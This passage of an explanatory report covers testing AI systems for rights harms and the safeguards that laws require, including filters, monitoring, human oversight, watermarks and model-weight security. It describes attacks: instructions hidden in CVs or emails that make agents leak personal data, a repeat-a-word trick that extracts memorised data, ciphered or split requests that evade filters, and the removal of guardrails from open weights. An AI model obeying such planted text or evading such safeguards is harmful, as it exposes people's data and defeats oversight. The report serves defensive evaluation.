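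That last finding undermines the department's main evidence that there was no problem. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told city councillors that it had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

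Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits, give the fullest account of the city's reply to the Comptroller in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and seek technical advice. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint, find out why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the possible violations the state had found. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool nobody has told them about, so enforcement that relies on complaints will probably miss the employers that disclose least.

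The city may now be changing course. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money and staff and a research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so serious enforcement could quickly become expensive for employers that have ignored the law.

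### Error rates and calibration

The impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool selected the right people, so testers also need two error rates. If a tool is meant to find people with a certain quality, its false negative rate is the share of people with that quality whom it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of people without it whom it selects. System B produces a false negative when it fails to shortlist someone who would have done the job well.

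Employers rarely learn about these mistakes, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. One remedy is to interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants and hire the good ones. This costs money, but without it the tool's records mostly cover applicants it ranked highly.

A third measure is calibration, or whether a score means the same thing for every group. If a tool is well calibrated, about 60% of the people it scores at 60% succeed, whichever group they belong to. A tool generally can't have both calibrated scores and equal error rates across groups, though both seem reasonable to require.

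The best-known dispute over testing AI systems for human-rights harms concerned COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) recounts that ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even when the groups' error rates differ.

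For example, suppose System B gives each applicant a high or low score, and the employer shortlists everyone with a high score. In both groups below, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do the job well, so the score is perfectly calibrated.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scorers | 100, of whom 60 would do well | 50, of whom 30 would do well |
| Low scorers | 100, of whom 20 would do well | 150, of whom 30 would do well |
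| Base rate (all who would do well) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| False negative rate | 20 of 80 (25%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

A good applicant from Group 2 is twice as likely to miss the shortlist as a good applicant from Group 1. The employer could correct this by also shortlisting half of Group 2's low scorers at random. That would bring Group 2's false negative rate down to 25%, but raise its false positive rate to 57%. Only 36% of the people shortlisted from Group 2 would then do well, compared with 60% from Group 1.

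The conflict isn't peculiar to these numbers. Let p be a group's base rate, m its false negative rate, and v the share of shortlisted people who would do well. Counting the people in each category gives

false positive rate = (1 − m) × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If two groups have the same m and v but different base rates, the last term differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The groups can match on all three measures only if their base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

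The provider therefore has to choose, and the best guide is which mistake does more damage. In hiring it is the false negative, which denies someone a job, while in bail decisions it is the false positive, which can keep a harmless person in jail.

Testers should also question the base rates. The California committee's paper describes a healthcare tool that gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions. Similarly, if the managers whose ratings System B learned from had underrated women, its scores could be perfectly calibrated to those ratings and still be unfair.

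### Changing the conditions and the population

A tool can also treat groups differently because it is used on them under different conditions. Testers check for this by changing one condition at a time. For System B, they could delete the dates from a CV, rewrite the cover letter in Nigerian or Scottish English, or use applications from a country where the provider has no customers. For a tool that scores video interviews, they could dim the lights. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes research in which applicants raised their scores on video tools by wearing glasses or putting more books on the shelf behind them. Schellmann got consistently high scores from one hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

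Testing on a different population is just as important. The committee's paper also describes the Ohio Risk Assessment System, whose makers trained it on only 452 defendants from Ohio before several other states used it. A sepsis prediction tool did well in its developer's tests, but a later study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A provider that wants to sell System B in a new country should therefore test it there first.

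Testers should report the result for the worst-off group as well as the average. They need to identify that group carefully. If a tool treats 20 groups alike and the test for each group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testers should confirm a bad result on new data before acting on it, and collect extra data on small groups instead of leaving them out.

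The most detailed public results by demographic group come from the face recognition tests of NIST, the US standards institute. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same large sets of photographs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, failures to match two photographs of the same person depend heavily on image quality. Under-exposure affects dark-skinned people, over-exposure affects fair-skinned people, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height affects very tall and very short people. Better photography can therefore remove some of the differences between groups. But false matches between different people vary by group even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group.

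NIST's tables show each algorithm's lowest and highest error rates across groups, and the ratio of the highest to the average. *Face Recognition*, by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (June 2026), gives figures for one algorithm tested on men aged 20 to 35. The nominal false match rate at its threshold was about 1 in 33,000, but the measured rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on the men's region of birth. A border agency that looked only at the nominal rate would have underestimated false matches for the group with the highest rate by a factor of about 20.

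The gaps can be much larger when an algorithm searches a whole database for a face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for European women, and another in which the rate for West African women was about 19 times the European rate. In a better result, the rate was no more than three times that for Eastern European women, so gaps of 200 times are avoidable.

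Part of the difference comes from the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. This gave the algorithm more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. If false matches happen mainly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, the imbalance accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which would leave a gap of about 60-fold. The same correction would widen the West African gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the database held only 10,675 West African women. NIST warns that the figures don't apply to other databases, so a police force or shop should test an algorithm on a database like its own.

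A stricter match threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones, and most systems must use one threshold for everyone. Which error matters more depends on the use. A false match at a casino might get someone free drinks, but in a shop it can get an innocent customer thrown out. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system produced thousands of false matches.

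### Stereotypes and false claims

Model A mostly writes about people rather than selecting them, so there may be no selection rate to compare. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports that the prominent bias audits of language models cover high-stakes settings such as hiring and child protection. The study instead sampled everyday activities and examined whether the size of a disparity matched what people thought most important. Stereotypes in ordinary tasks can do harm even when they don't affect anyone's employment.

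Testers can adapt the method of paired CVs. They could give a model facts about 500 employees and ask for two reference letters for each, changing only the name. Readers who can't see the names would count how often each letter praises ability or mentions family. Some of these readers should belong to the groups concerned, because others may not recognise an insult. A separate test should ask about real people with little public presence and check the answers for invented crimes or illnesses, because a model with an average accuracy of 99% can still harm someone by falsely calling them a fraudster.

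### Leaked personal data

A model can memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to strangers. To measure this, Model A's developer could add 1,000 invented people to the data before training, each with a made-up phone number, and later ask the model for those numbers. The developer should also ask for the numbers of 1,000 invented people who were left out of the data. If the model gives 30 correct numbers for the first group and none for the second, it has memorised about 3% of the invented numbers in its training data. Repeating some entries ten or a hundred times in the data would show how much more easily the model memorises facts that appear on many websites.

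Testers who receive a finished model can give it the beginning of real documents and see whether it continues them word for word. They should also try strange requests. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced memorised text, including real people's contact details, that ordinary questions would not have revealed.

AI systems can also leak personal data they haven't memorised. An agent with access to someone's email might obey a message that asks it to forward a medical letter, so testers can put a fake letter in a test inbox and send such messages. System B holds thousands of CVs, and an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the system to print other applicants' addresses. If testers make 300 varied attempts and never get a fake applicant's address, the rule of three puts the success rate for that kind of attempt below about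 1%. A model can also infer facts that nobody gave it, such as where someone lives from the background of a holiday photograph. Volunteers who know the right answers can help test this.

### Sexual imagery made without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on "nudification" apps has made it important for providers of image generators to know whether their safeguards work. Testers can try to make a generator undress people in photographs without harming anyone, if those people are adult volunteers who have agreed to exactly that use. The volunteers should vary in age, build and skin colour, because a filter may recognise some bodies better than others. Testers should include indirect requests and requests in several languages, since the law takes foreseeable attempts at circumvention into account. They should also count false refusals of legitimate pictures, such as swimwear advertisements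 and medical illustrations.

The ban applies to a general image generator if the forbidden output is both reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, so testers need to check whether a request that succeeds once will succeed again. Suppose 12 of 600 attempts produce a forbidden image. The testers could repeat each of those 12 requests 20 times. If three succeed almost every time and nine never succeed again, the three are clearly reproducible and the provider should fix them first. The ban doesn't set a percentage, so it's arguable whether a request that works twice in 20 tries counts as reproducible.

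Safeguards against child sexual abuse material are hard to test because no volunteer can consent to being depicted. UK law also makes it a crime to make or possess such an image, even if software generated it. A tester who got past a safeguard and generated one could therefore commit an offence, so developers have often had to wait until criminals found the weakness.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this problem. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check before a model's release whether it can produce abuse images. The government also said that experts would help design rules to keep the material secure and protect the testers' wellbeing. The amendment doesn't oblige developers to ask for testing.

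Testers without legal permission to try generating child abuse images have to use indirect evidence. They can compare the training images with child-protection bodies' lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. They can check whether a filter blocks a written request before the generator starts. They can also test separately whether a model can produce adult pornography and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes, since a model with both abilities may be able to combine them. A provider can lower that risk by removing all sexual material from the training data. Indirect evidence is weaker than a direct attempt, because a model that doesn't obviously have these abilities may still produce an illegal image after further training.

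### Harms that resist measurement

Error rates don't measure some harms to rights. If a judge relies on a secret risk score, the defendant may be unable to find out what it was based on or to challenge it, and would then be denied a fair hearing even if the score were accurate.

Testers can examine parts of the appeals procedure. For example, they might plant an error in the files of 50 volunteers, have each of them appeal, and count how many get a clear explanation and a correction within a month. A good result would show that the appeals desk fixes obvious mistakes, but not that it gives difficult cases a fair hearing. Even human oversight can be a formality. The California committee's paper describes a tool that Toronto used to decide when its beaches were safe for swimming. Beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the tool's recommendations.

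A chilling effect on speech is harder still to measure, because the harm consists of things that people don't do. Someone who expects facial recognition at a demonstration may stay at home, and the camera's operator will have no record of it. Researchers can sometimes detect the effect afterwards. Jonathon Penney, for instance, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. But this method can't be used before a system is released, and a survey at that stage can only ask people to guess how they would behave.

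For such harms, lawmakers often restrict a practice outright instead of setting a test score that systems must reach. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) lists the EU AI Act's prohibitions, many of which have exceptions. The banned practices include emotion recognition at work and in schools, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and live facial recognition by police in public places. For high-risk systems that the Act allows, public bodies must write rights impact assessments, which can describe harms that can't be counted, such as the loss of a fair hearing, and explain how people can challenge a decision.

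## The technical safeguards that rules ask for

If tests show that a lawful system can cause serious harm, its provider has to reduce the risk before release. Laws and codes on AI mostly call for the same dozen or so safeguards. Some change the model, some are built into the software around it, and others depend on the people who use it.

Developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth and notes that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, only 1% get past both. But if neither filter can read cipher, and 8% of dangerous requests are written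 in it, at least 8% get past both. Adding a filter can also increase false refusals, since two filters that each block 1% of harmless requests can block nearly 2% between them.

### Training data and refusals

A developer can remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. A program scans the documents and discards, for example, papers on making viruses more transmissible. The EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, starting with filtering training data. Under a 2024 Chinese technical document, the forerunner of the national standard for chatbots, providers were not to use a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful.

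In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models on data filtered to remove material on biological threats. The models remained poor at the subject even after extensive further training on it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also suits only narrow subjects. A model that writes good software needs most of the knowledge an attacker needs, so Model A's developer couldn't filter out the knowledge behind the water-plant attack without ruining its main product. Filtering mistakes are also expensive, because correcting one can mean training the model again.

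Training a model to refuse is cheaper, since it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. The developer gives the model thousands of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. However, the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and people can still reach it by disguising a request or training the model further. The EU Code offers refusal training as one option. China's standard sets a pass mark for refusals, and in practice developers need refusal training, a filter or both to meet it.

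### Filters, monitoring and staged access

An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both are usually smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content. Output filters have an advantage because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous instructions somewhere, however innocent the request looks. Attackers respond by asking for the answer in code or in fragments. Filters also make a model more expensive to run. The version Anthropic described in early 2025 added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, though later designs added much less.

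The EU Code lists filters as an option. The provider of a general image generator could hardly comply with the EU's ban on sexual imagery made without consent unless it used a filter, though the ban doesn't mention filters.

A filter that checks one exchange at a time is weak against the two programmers in the water-plant scenario, who spread innocent-looking requests over a month. Monitoring covers everything an account does, so it can connect a question about chlorine pumps in week one with a question about password resets in week three. It also reduces privacy, because the developer has to keep and sometimes read conversations that may include medical or legal secrets. The programmers could still try to avoid detection by splitting the job across five accounts.

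Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023, require services to verify their users' identities. The EU Code suggests a narrower version, in which a developer first gives vetted users access to a model and widens access as monitoring shows how people use it. Model A's developer could let security staff at water companies use functions that it blocks for the public. This would shut out some people with good reasons for access, such as freelance security researchers, and a criminal could still borrow an approved account.

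### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that a machine makes alone.

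*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the goals and reviews overall results. Being on or over the loop saves time, but more mistakes take effect before anyone notices them.

These labels can hide gaps in oversight. A recruiter who gets 600 applications and reads only the 20 that System B ranks highest is in the loop for those 20, but nobody oversees the other 580. The recruiter can reject a weak applicant who made the shortlist, but won't notice a strong one ranked 300th.

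Even people who look at a case tend to defer to the machine, a habit known as automation bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in a simulated hiring task. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time.

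The participants had little time and no real vacancy to fill, and since the applicants were about equally good, following the AI seemed to have no downside. A recruiter might resist the tool more if it rejected an obviously better applicant. But a biased tool can do much of its harm among similar applicants, where no single choice looks wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people who had worked in hiring or used AI before were less affected.

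People also defer to automated recommendations outside hiring. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 1999 aviation study found that people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and checked their other instruments less when they had automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Deference can also fade without anyone planning it. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations when it was new, then gradually returned to their old habits.

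Evidence from a working recruitment service is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at an AI's suggested candidates before searching the database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more people produced the fairest lists.

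Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed in other ways. They also worked in much better conditions than those in the laboratory. They typically viewed 84 CVs for a vacancy, the database hid names, photographs and gender, and they could easily find alternatives to the AI's choices. This suggests that human oversight can work when reviewers have time, other options and responsibility for the result.

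### Making reviewers less deferential

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software required them to think first, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer may be tempted to switch them off. For System B, the recruiter could judge a sample of CVs before seeing any rankings, then look into any disagreements with the system.

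Explaining the AI's output is less dependable. In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, explanations only sometimes reduced over-reliance, mainly when the task was difficult. Reviewers at least need to see the material behind a score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. A reviewer who sees only a score of 43 can do little with it, but one who also has the recording and transcript might notice that the software transcribed the applicant's words incorrectly because of their accent.

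Training can help somewhat. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. The CV task followed in the same study, so the result doesn't show that the effect would last through six months of ordinary work.

Better software can make human review worse. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. An employer can counter this by planting a few CVs with deliberately wrong rankings each month and telling reviewers how many they caught.

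None of these measures works without enough time. If System B badly misplaces 30 of the 600 applicants, and a recruiter who spends four minutes on each CV notices 80% of such errors, reading every CV takes 40 hours and catches 24 of them. A recruiter with four hours can read 60 CVs and, choosing at random, will catch two or three errors. The recruiter would do better to choose CVs with unusual layouts or career gaps, and those of applicants just below the cutoff. Even then, proper oversight uses some of the time that the employer bought System B to save.

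Article 14 covers only part of this. It requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. Wilson and colleagues found that even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor could still follow its bias in some circumstances. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The employer largely controls the context, for example by setting how many CVs a recruiter has to read in a day.

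The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of two checkers independently misses 20% of false matches, only 4% get past both. The second check adds much less if the second checker can see that the first approved the match. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

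### Logs, permissions and stop functions

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. For System B, a useful log would include the CV as the software read it, the model version, the ranking and any changes people made to the ranking. Storing logs is cheap, but they contain personal data that needs protection, and they can prevent problems only if someone reads them.

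Limits on tools and permissions are more dependable, because they don't require the model to behave well. If System B has no function for sending messages, an instruction hidden in a CV can't make it email applicants' addresses to a stranger. Model A could be allowed to read a customer's files but not delete them, and be required to get approval before making a payment. Such limits are an obvious way to meet the AI Act's requirement in Article 15 to withstand manipulated inputs, though the Act doesn't name them. Each limit makes the product less useful, and a user who is asked for approval 50 times a day will start approving requests without checking them.

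Article 14 names a stop button or similar procedure. *Recital 75* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also suggests a fail-safe plan that makes the system interrupt itself when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. System B might normally fail to read 2% of CVs. If that share jumped to 15%, the system could stop ranking applications and pass them to recruiters.

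The usefulness of a stop function depends on what happens after the system stops. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may leave both copies unusable, which is why the Act requires a "safe state". An employer that has dismissed most of its recruiters may have nobody to take over when System B stops.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code on marking, shows how the duty becomes more specific at each level. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The guidelines let providers choose one technique or several. The code requires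 signatories to use two specific techniques together on most content that people will share online.

Signed metadata is a note in the file recording that an AI system produced it, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. A screenshot of the content doesn't include this note. A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people can't notice but software can detect. Watermarks can survive a screenshot, although determined editing may destroy them.

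Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two at each step, and nudges the model towards one half. Ordinary writing takes about half its tokens from the favoured halves. If marked text takes 65%, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about 130 favoured ones, which ordinary writing reaches only about once in 75,000 passages. In a passage of 20 tokens, the same share is 13 tokens, which ordinary writing reaches about once in eight passages. This helps explain why the code requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens.

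Rewriting weakens the mark further. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens with their own words, the number of favoured tokens falls to about 115, which about one in 50 unmarked passages also reaches. A teacher who relied on that threshold would accuse many innocent students. The code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until the detectors become more reliable. Other detectors must generally be free to use.

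The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exemptions from the duty for source code, very short sequences of characters and standard editing. People who use AI privately don't have to label the deepfakes they post, although the provider of the software must still mark its output. Signatories of the code promise to keep existing metadata marks when their systems alter a file and to forbid users from removing them, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content*, but that ban won't stop fraudsters.

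The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, although Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. But a mark only records where content came from. A sexual image of a classmate does the same harm with a perfect watermark, so marking can't replace safeguards that prevent such images.

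### Protecting the model file

A thief who copies Model A's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or identity checks. Article 55 therefore requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and California's law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

The EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is far more detailed. A signatory must decide which attackers, including insiders, it intends to keep out. It must register every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, review at least every six months who and what has access, and run background checks on people who could access them. It must also guard against the model copying itself to outside systems. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that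 achieves the same objective.

One suggested measure is to limit how fast the servers can send out data, which slows theft because model weights are large files. If Model A's weights fill two terabytes and the servers can send out only 20 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy them over the network, which gives the security team time to notice. Such controls also slow down the developer's own researchers, and an employee with legitimate access remains hard to stop.

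The security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. They also end when the developer publishes the weights.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters, monitoring, identity checks and stop function have no effect. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can remove it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by a US government agency, notes that removing it takes far less money and skill than training a new model. Removal can take only minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. It describes a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered.

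A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among the ten gaps it found in the UK's arrangements. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain largely effective after publication.

EU law doesn't exempt open-weight models from Article 55. Under the Code, safeguards must suit the way the developer distributes the model and withstand attacks that include further training, so the developer can't count a filter as a safeguard if users won't run it. If Model A missed its pass mark for biology, its developer could still sell access to it once extra safeguards had passed their own test. But the developer couldn't sensibly publish the weights, because those safeguards would no longer apply.

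The law firm William Fry explains that open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which includes the requirement to mark AI-generated content. The Commission's guidelines encourage developers to build marks into the model itself, but a user who controls the software may still be able to disable them.

Developers of open-weight models have a serious case against restrictions. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that restrictions would make advanced models less transparent, hinder research on safety, bias and how models work internally, and might push investment and talent into more permissive countries. Open weights also let a hospital or employer process sensitive records without sending them to another company. Outside researchers can examine a model in ways its developer might not allow, and keep using the same version after the developer has switched to a newer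 one.

The economic benefits are plausible but harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank CFG, estimates them mostly from studies of open science and open-source software. It also cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, about twice the number from the year before.

Built-in safeguards still have some value after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says they can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and give other companies something to build into their products. Developers argue that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. This argument is persuasive for most models, but not for the first to cross a dangerous threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading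 closed ones, so withholding that first model may give defenders only a few months. That time could still be valuable if they use it to repair software or improve the detection of outbreaks.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers, with full openness only when credible evidence shows that developers can manage the risks. Tech Policy Press argues that government reviews should cover open models even though users can remove the guardrails. These reviews would be most useful if the testers removed the guardrails themselves, since some users will.

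### Naming a safeguard or setting a goal

The table brings the safeguards together. "Option" means that the EU Code gives the safeguard as an example without requiring it.

| Safeguard | Main harm | Where the rules ask for it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering of training data | Weapons advice | EU Code (option) | Users can supply the missing facts |
| Training to refuse | Dangerous advice | EU Code (option); in effect, China's standard | Disguised requests and further training |
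| Input and output filters | Weapons, cyberattack, sexual imagery | EU Code (option); in effect, the EU imagery ban | Ciphers, split requests, false refusals |
| Monitoring of use | Misuse over weeks or months | EU Code (option) | Multiple accounts, loss of privacy |
| Identity checks and staged access | Misuse by strangers | China's synthetic-media rules (identity); EU Code (staged access, option) | Borrowed accounts, exclusion of honest users |
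| Human oversight | Wrong or unfair decisions | AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewers defer to the machine |
| Logs | Harms that need investigation | AI Act, Article 12 | Nobody reads them |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Leaks, unintended actions | In effect, AI Act, Article 15 | A less useful product, careless approvals |
| Stop or fallback function | Malfunction, loss of control | AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody ready to take over |
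| Marks on content | Deception | AI Act, Article 50 | People can remove them |
| Security against theft | Misuse of a stolen model | AI Act, Article 55; EU Code; California SB 53 | Insiders |

The AI Act names content marks, logs, human oversight and a stop function. An official can check fairly quickly whether these exist, and a small company such as System B's provider knows what it has to build. Content marks also need some common method, because a detector is much less useful if it recognises only one company's images. But a company can install the right feature and get little from it. For example, an employer can formally have human oversight even if its reviewer approves every ranking.

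Article 55 requires Model A's developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't say how. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois also let developers choose their safeguards, but require them to publish what they do. This flexibility suits a field in which attacks change every few months. If a 2022 law had required lists of banned keywords, the requirement would now be outdated, but developers would still be paying to maintain the lists. Flexible rules also let developers spend money where their own tests found failures.

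The drawback is uncertainty. CSET called the AI Act "relatively vague" about how developers should meet these duties, and a regulator must establish what a good safeguard would have been before challenging a weak one. The EU's codes supply some of the missing detail. CSET points out that signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, which gives developers some reason to adopt even optional measures.

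The marking rules combine the two styles quite well. The Act sets the goals, and the code names two techniques that currently seem good enough but allows others that prove equivalent. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Legislators could use the same structure for human oversight, with a code that specifies workloads and the use of planted errors, and that changes as the evidence improves.

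### Choosing safeguards for Model A and System B

Model A's developer could filter virology out of the training data, because the subject is narrow, and rely on other safeguards against cyberattack. For the water-plant scenario, it would need refusal training, an output filter that recognises working attack code, and monitoring that follows each account for at least a month. Security professionals could get wider access after an identity check. When the model works as an agent, it should have only the permissions its task requires, and its user should be able to stop it. Its text and images need marks that show they are AI-generated, and its weights need strong protection against theft.

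System B mainly produces rankings for employers, so it has little use for weapons filters or content marks. Its provider should start by converting every CV to plain text and deleting anything a human reader couldn't see, which prevents the white-text trick and some of the layout errors. The tool should have no way to send messages. Recruiters should judge a sample of CVs before they see the rankings, including some from far down the list, and the log should record when they disagree with the tool. Hiding names, as Jobindex does, is easy and worthwhile, but the provider also has to check the rest of the CV for clues to traits such as gender, because Amazon's abandoned tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

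## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Model A's developer has now added refusal training, an output filter and account monitoring to guard against the water-plant attack. It doesn't yet know how much of the risk these safeguards remove, because its capability tests ran with them off. Safeguard tests, which run with them on, measure how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards and how often they obstruct honest users.

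### Five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides an evaluation into five steps. The institute wrote them for safeguards against misuse of frontier models, but most of the method would also suit System B.

The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. "Prevent cyberattacks" is too vague to test. Model A's developer could require that two competent programmers with ordinary accounts and a month to try can't get the model to write attack code that works on the replica of the plant's control software.

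It then lists the safeguards it relies on. The institute distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep people who seek such output from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. For Model A, these might be, respectively, the output filter, the identity check and a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws.

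The third step is to gather evidence. Red teams can attack the safeguards one at a time or all together, and programs can replay stored attacks or search for new ones. The institute recommends that outsiders either collect some of the evidence or review what the developer collected. Testing the safeguards separately requires unusual access. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also disabled some safeguards so that the testers could examine others in isolation.

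The developer also plans regular reassessments, because a safeguard that holds at release may fail against newer attacks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify concluding that the safeguards meet the requirement, and records its reasoning. The institute would like developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and publish a redacted version.

The final judgment is the hardest part because a red team's results don't translate directly into a level of risk. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes that testers estimate how much effort each safeguard adds for an attacker, combine the estimates, and use them to model how many would-be attackers would give up. The number of people who would try is still largely guesswork, so the method is probably better for comparing two sets of safeguards than for estimating the total risk.

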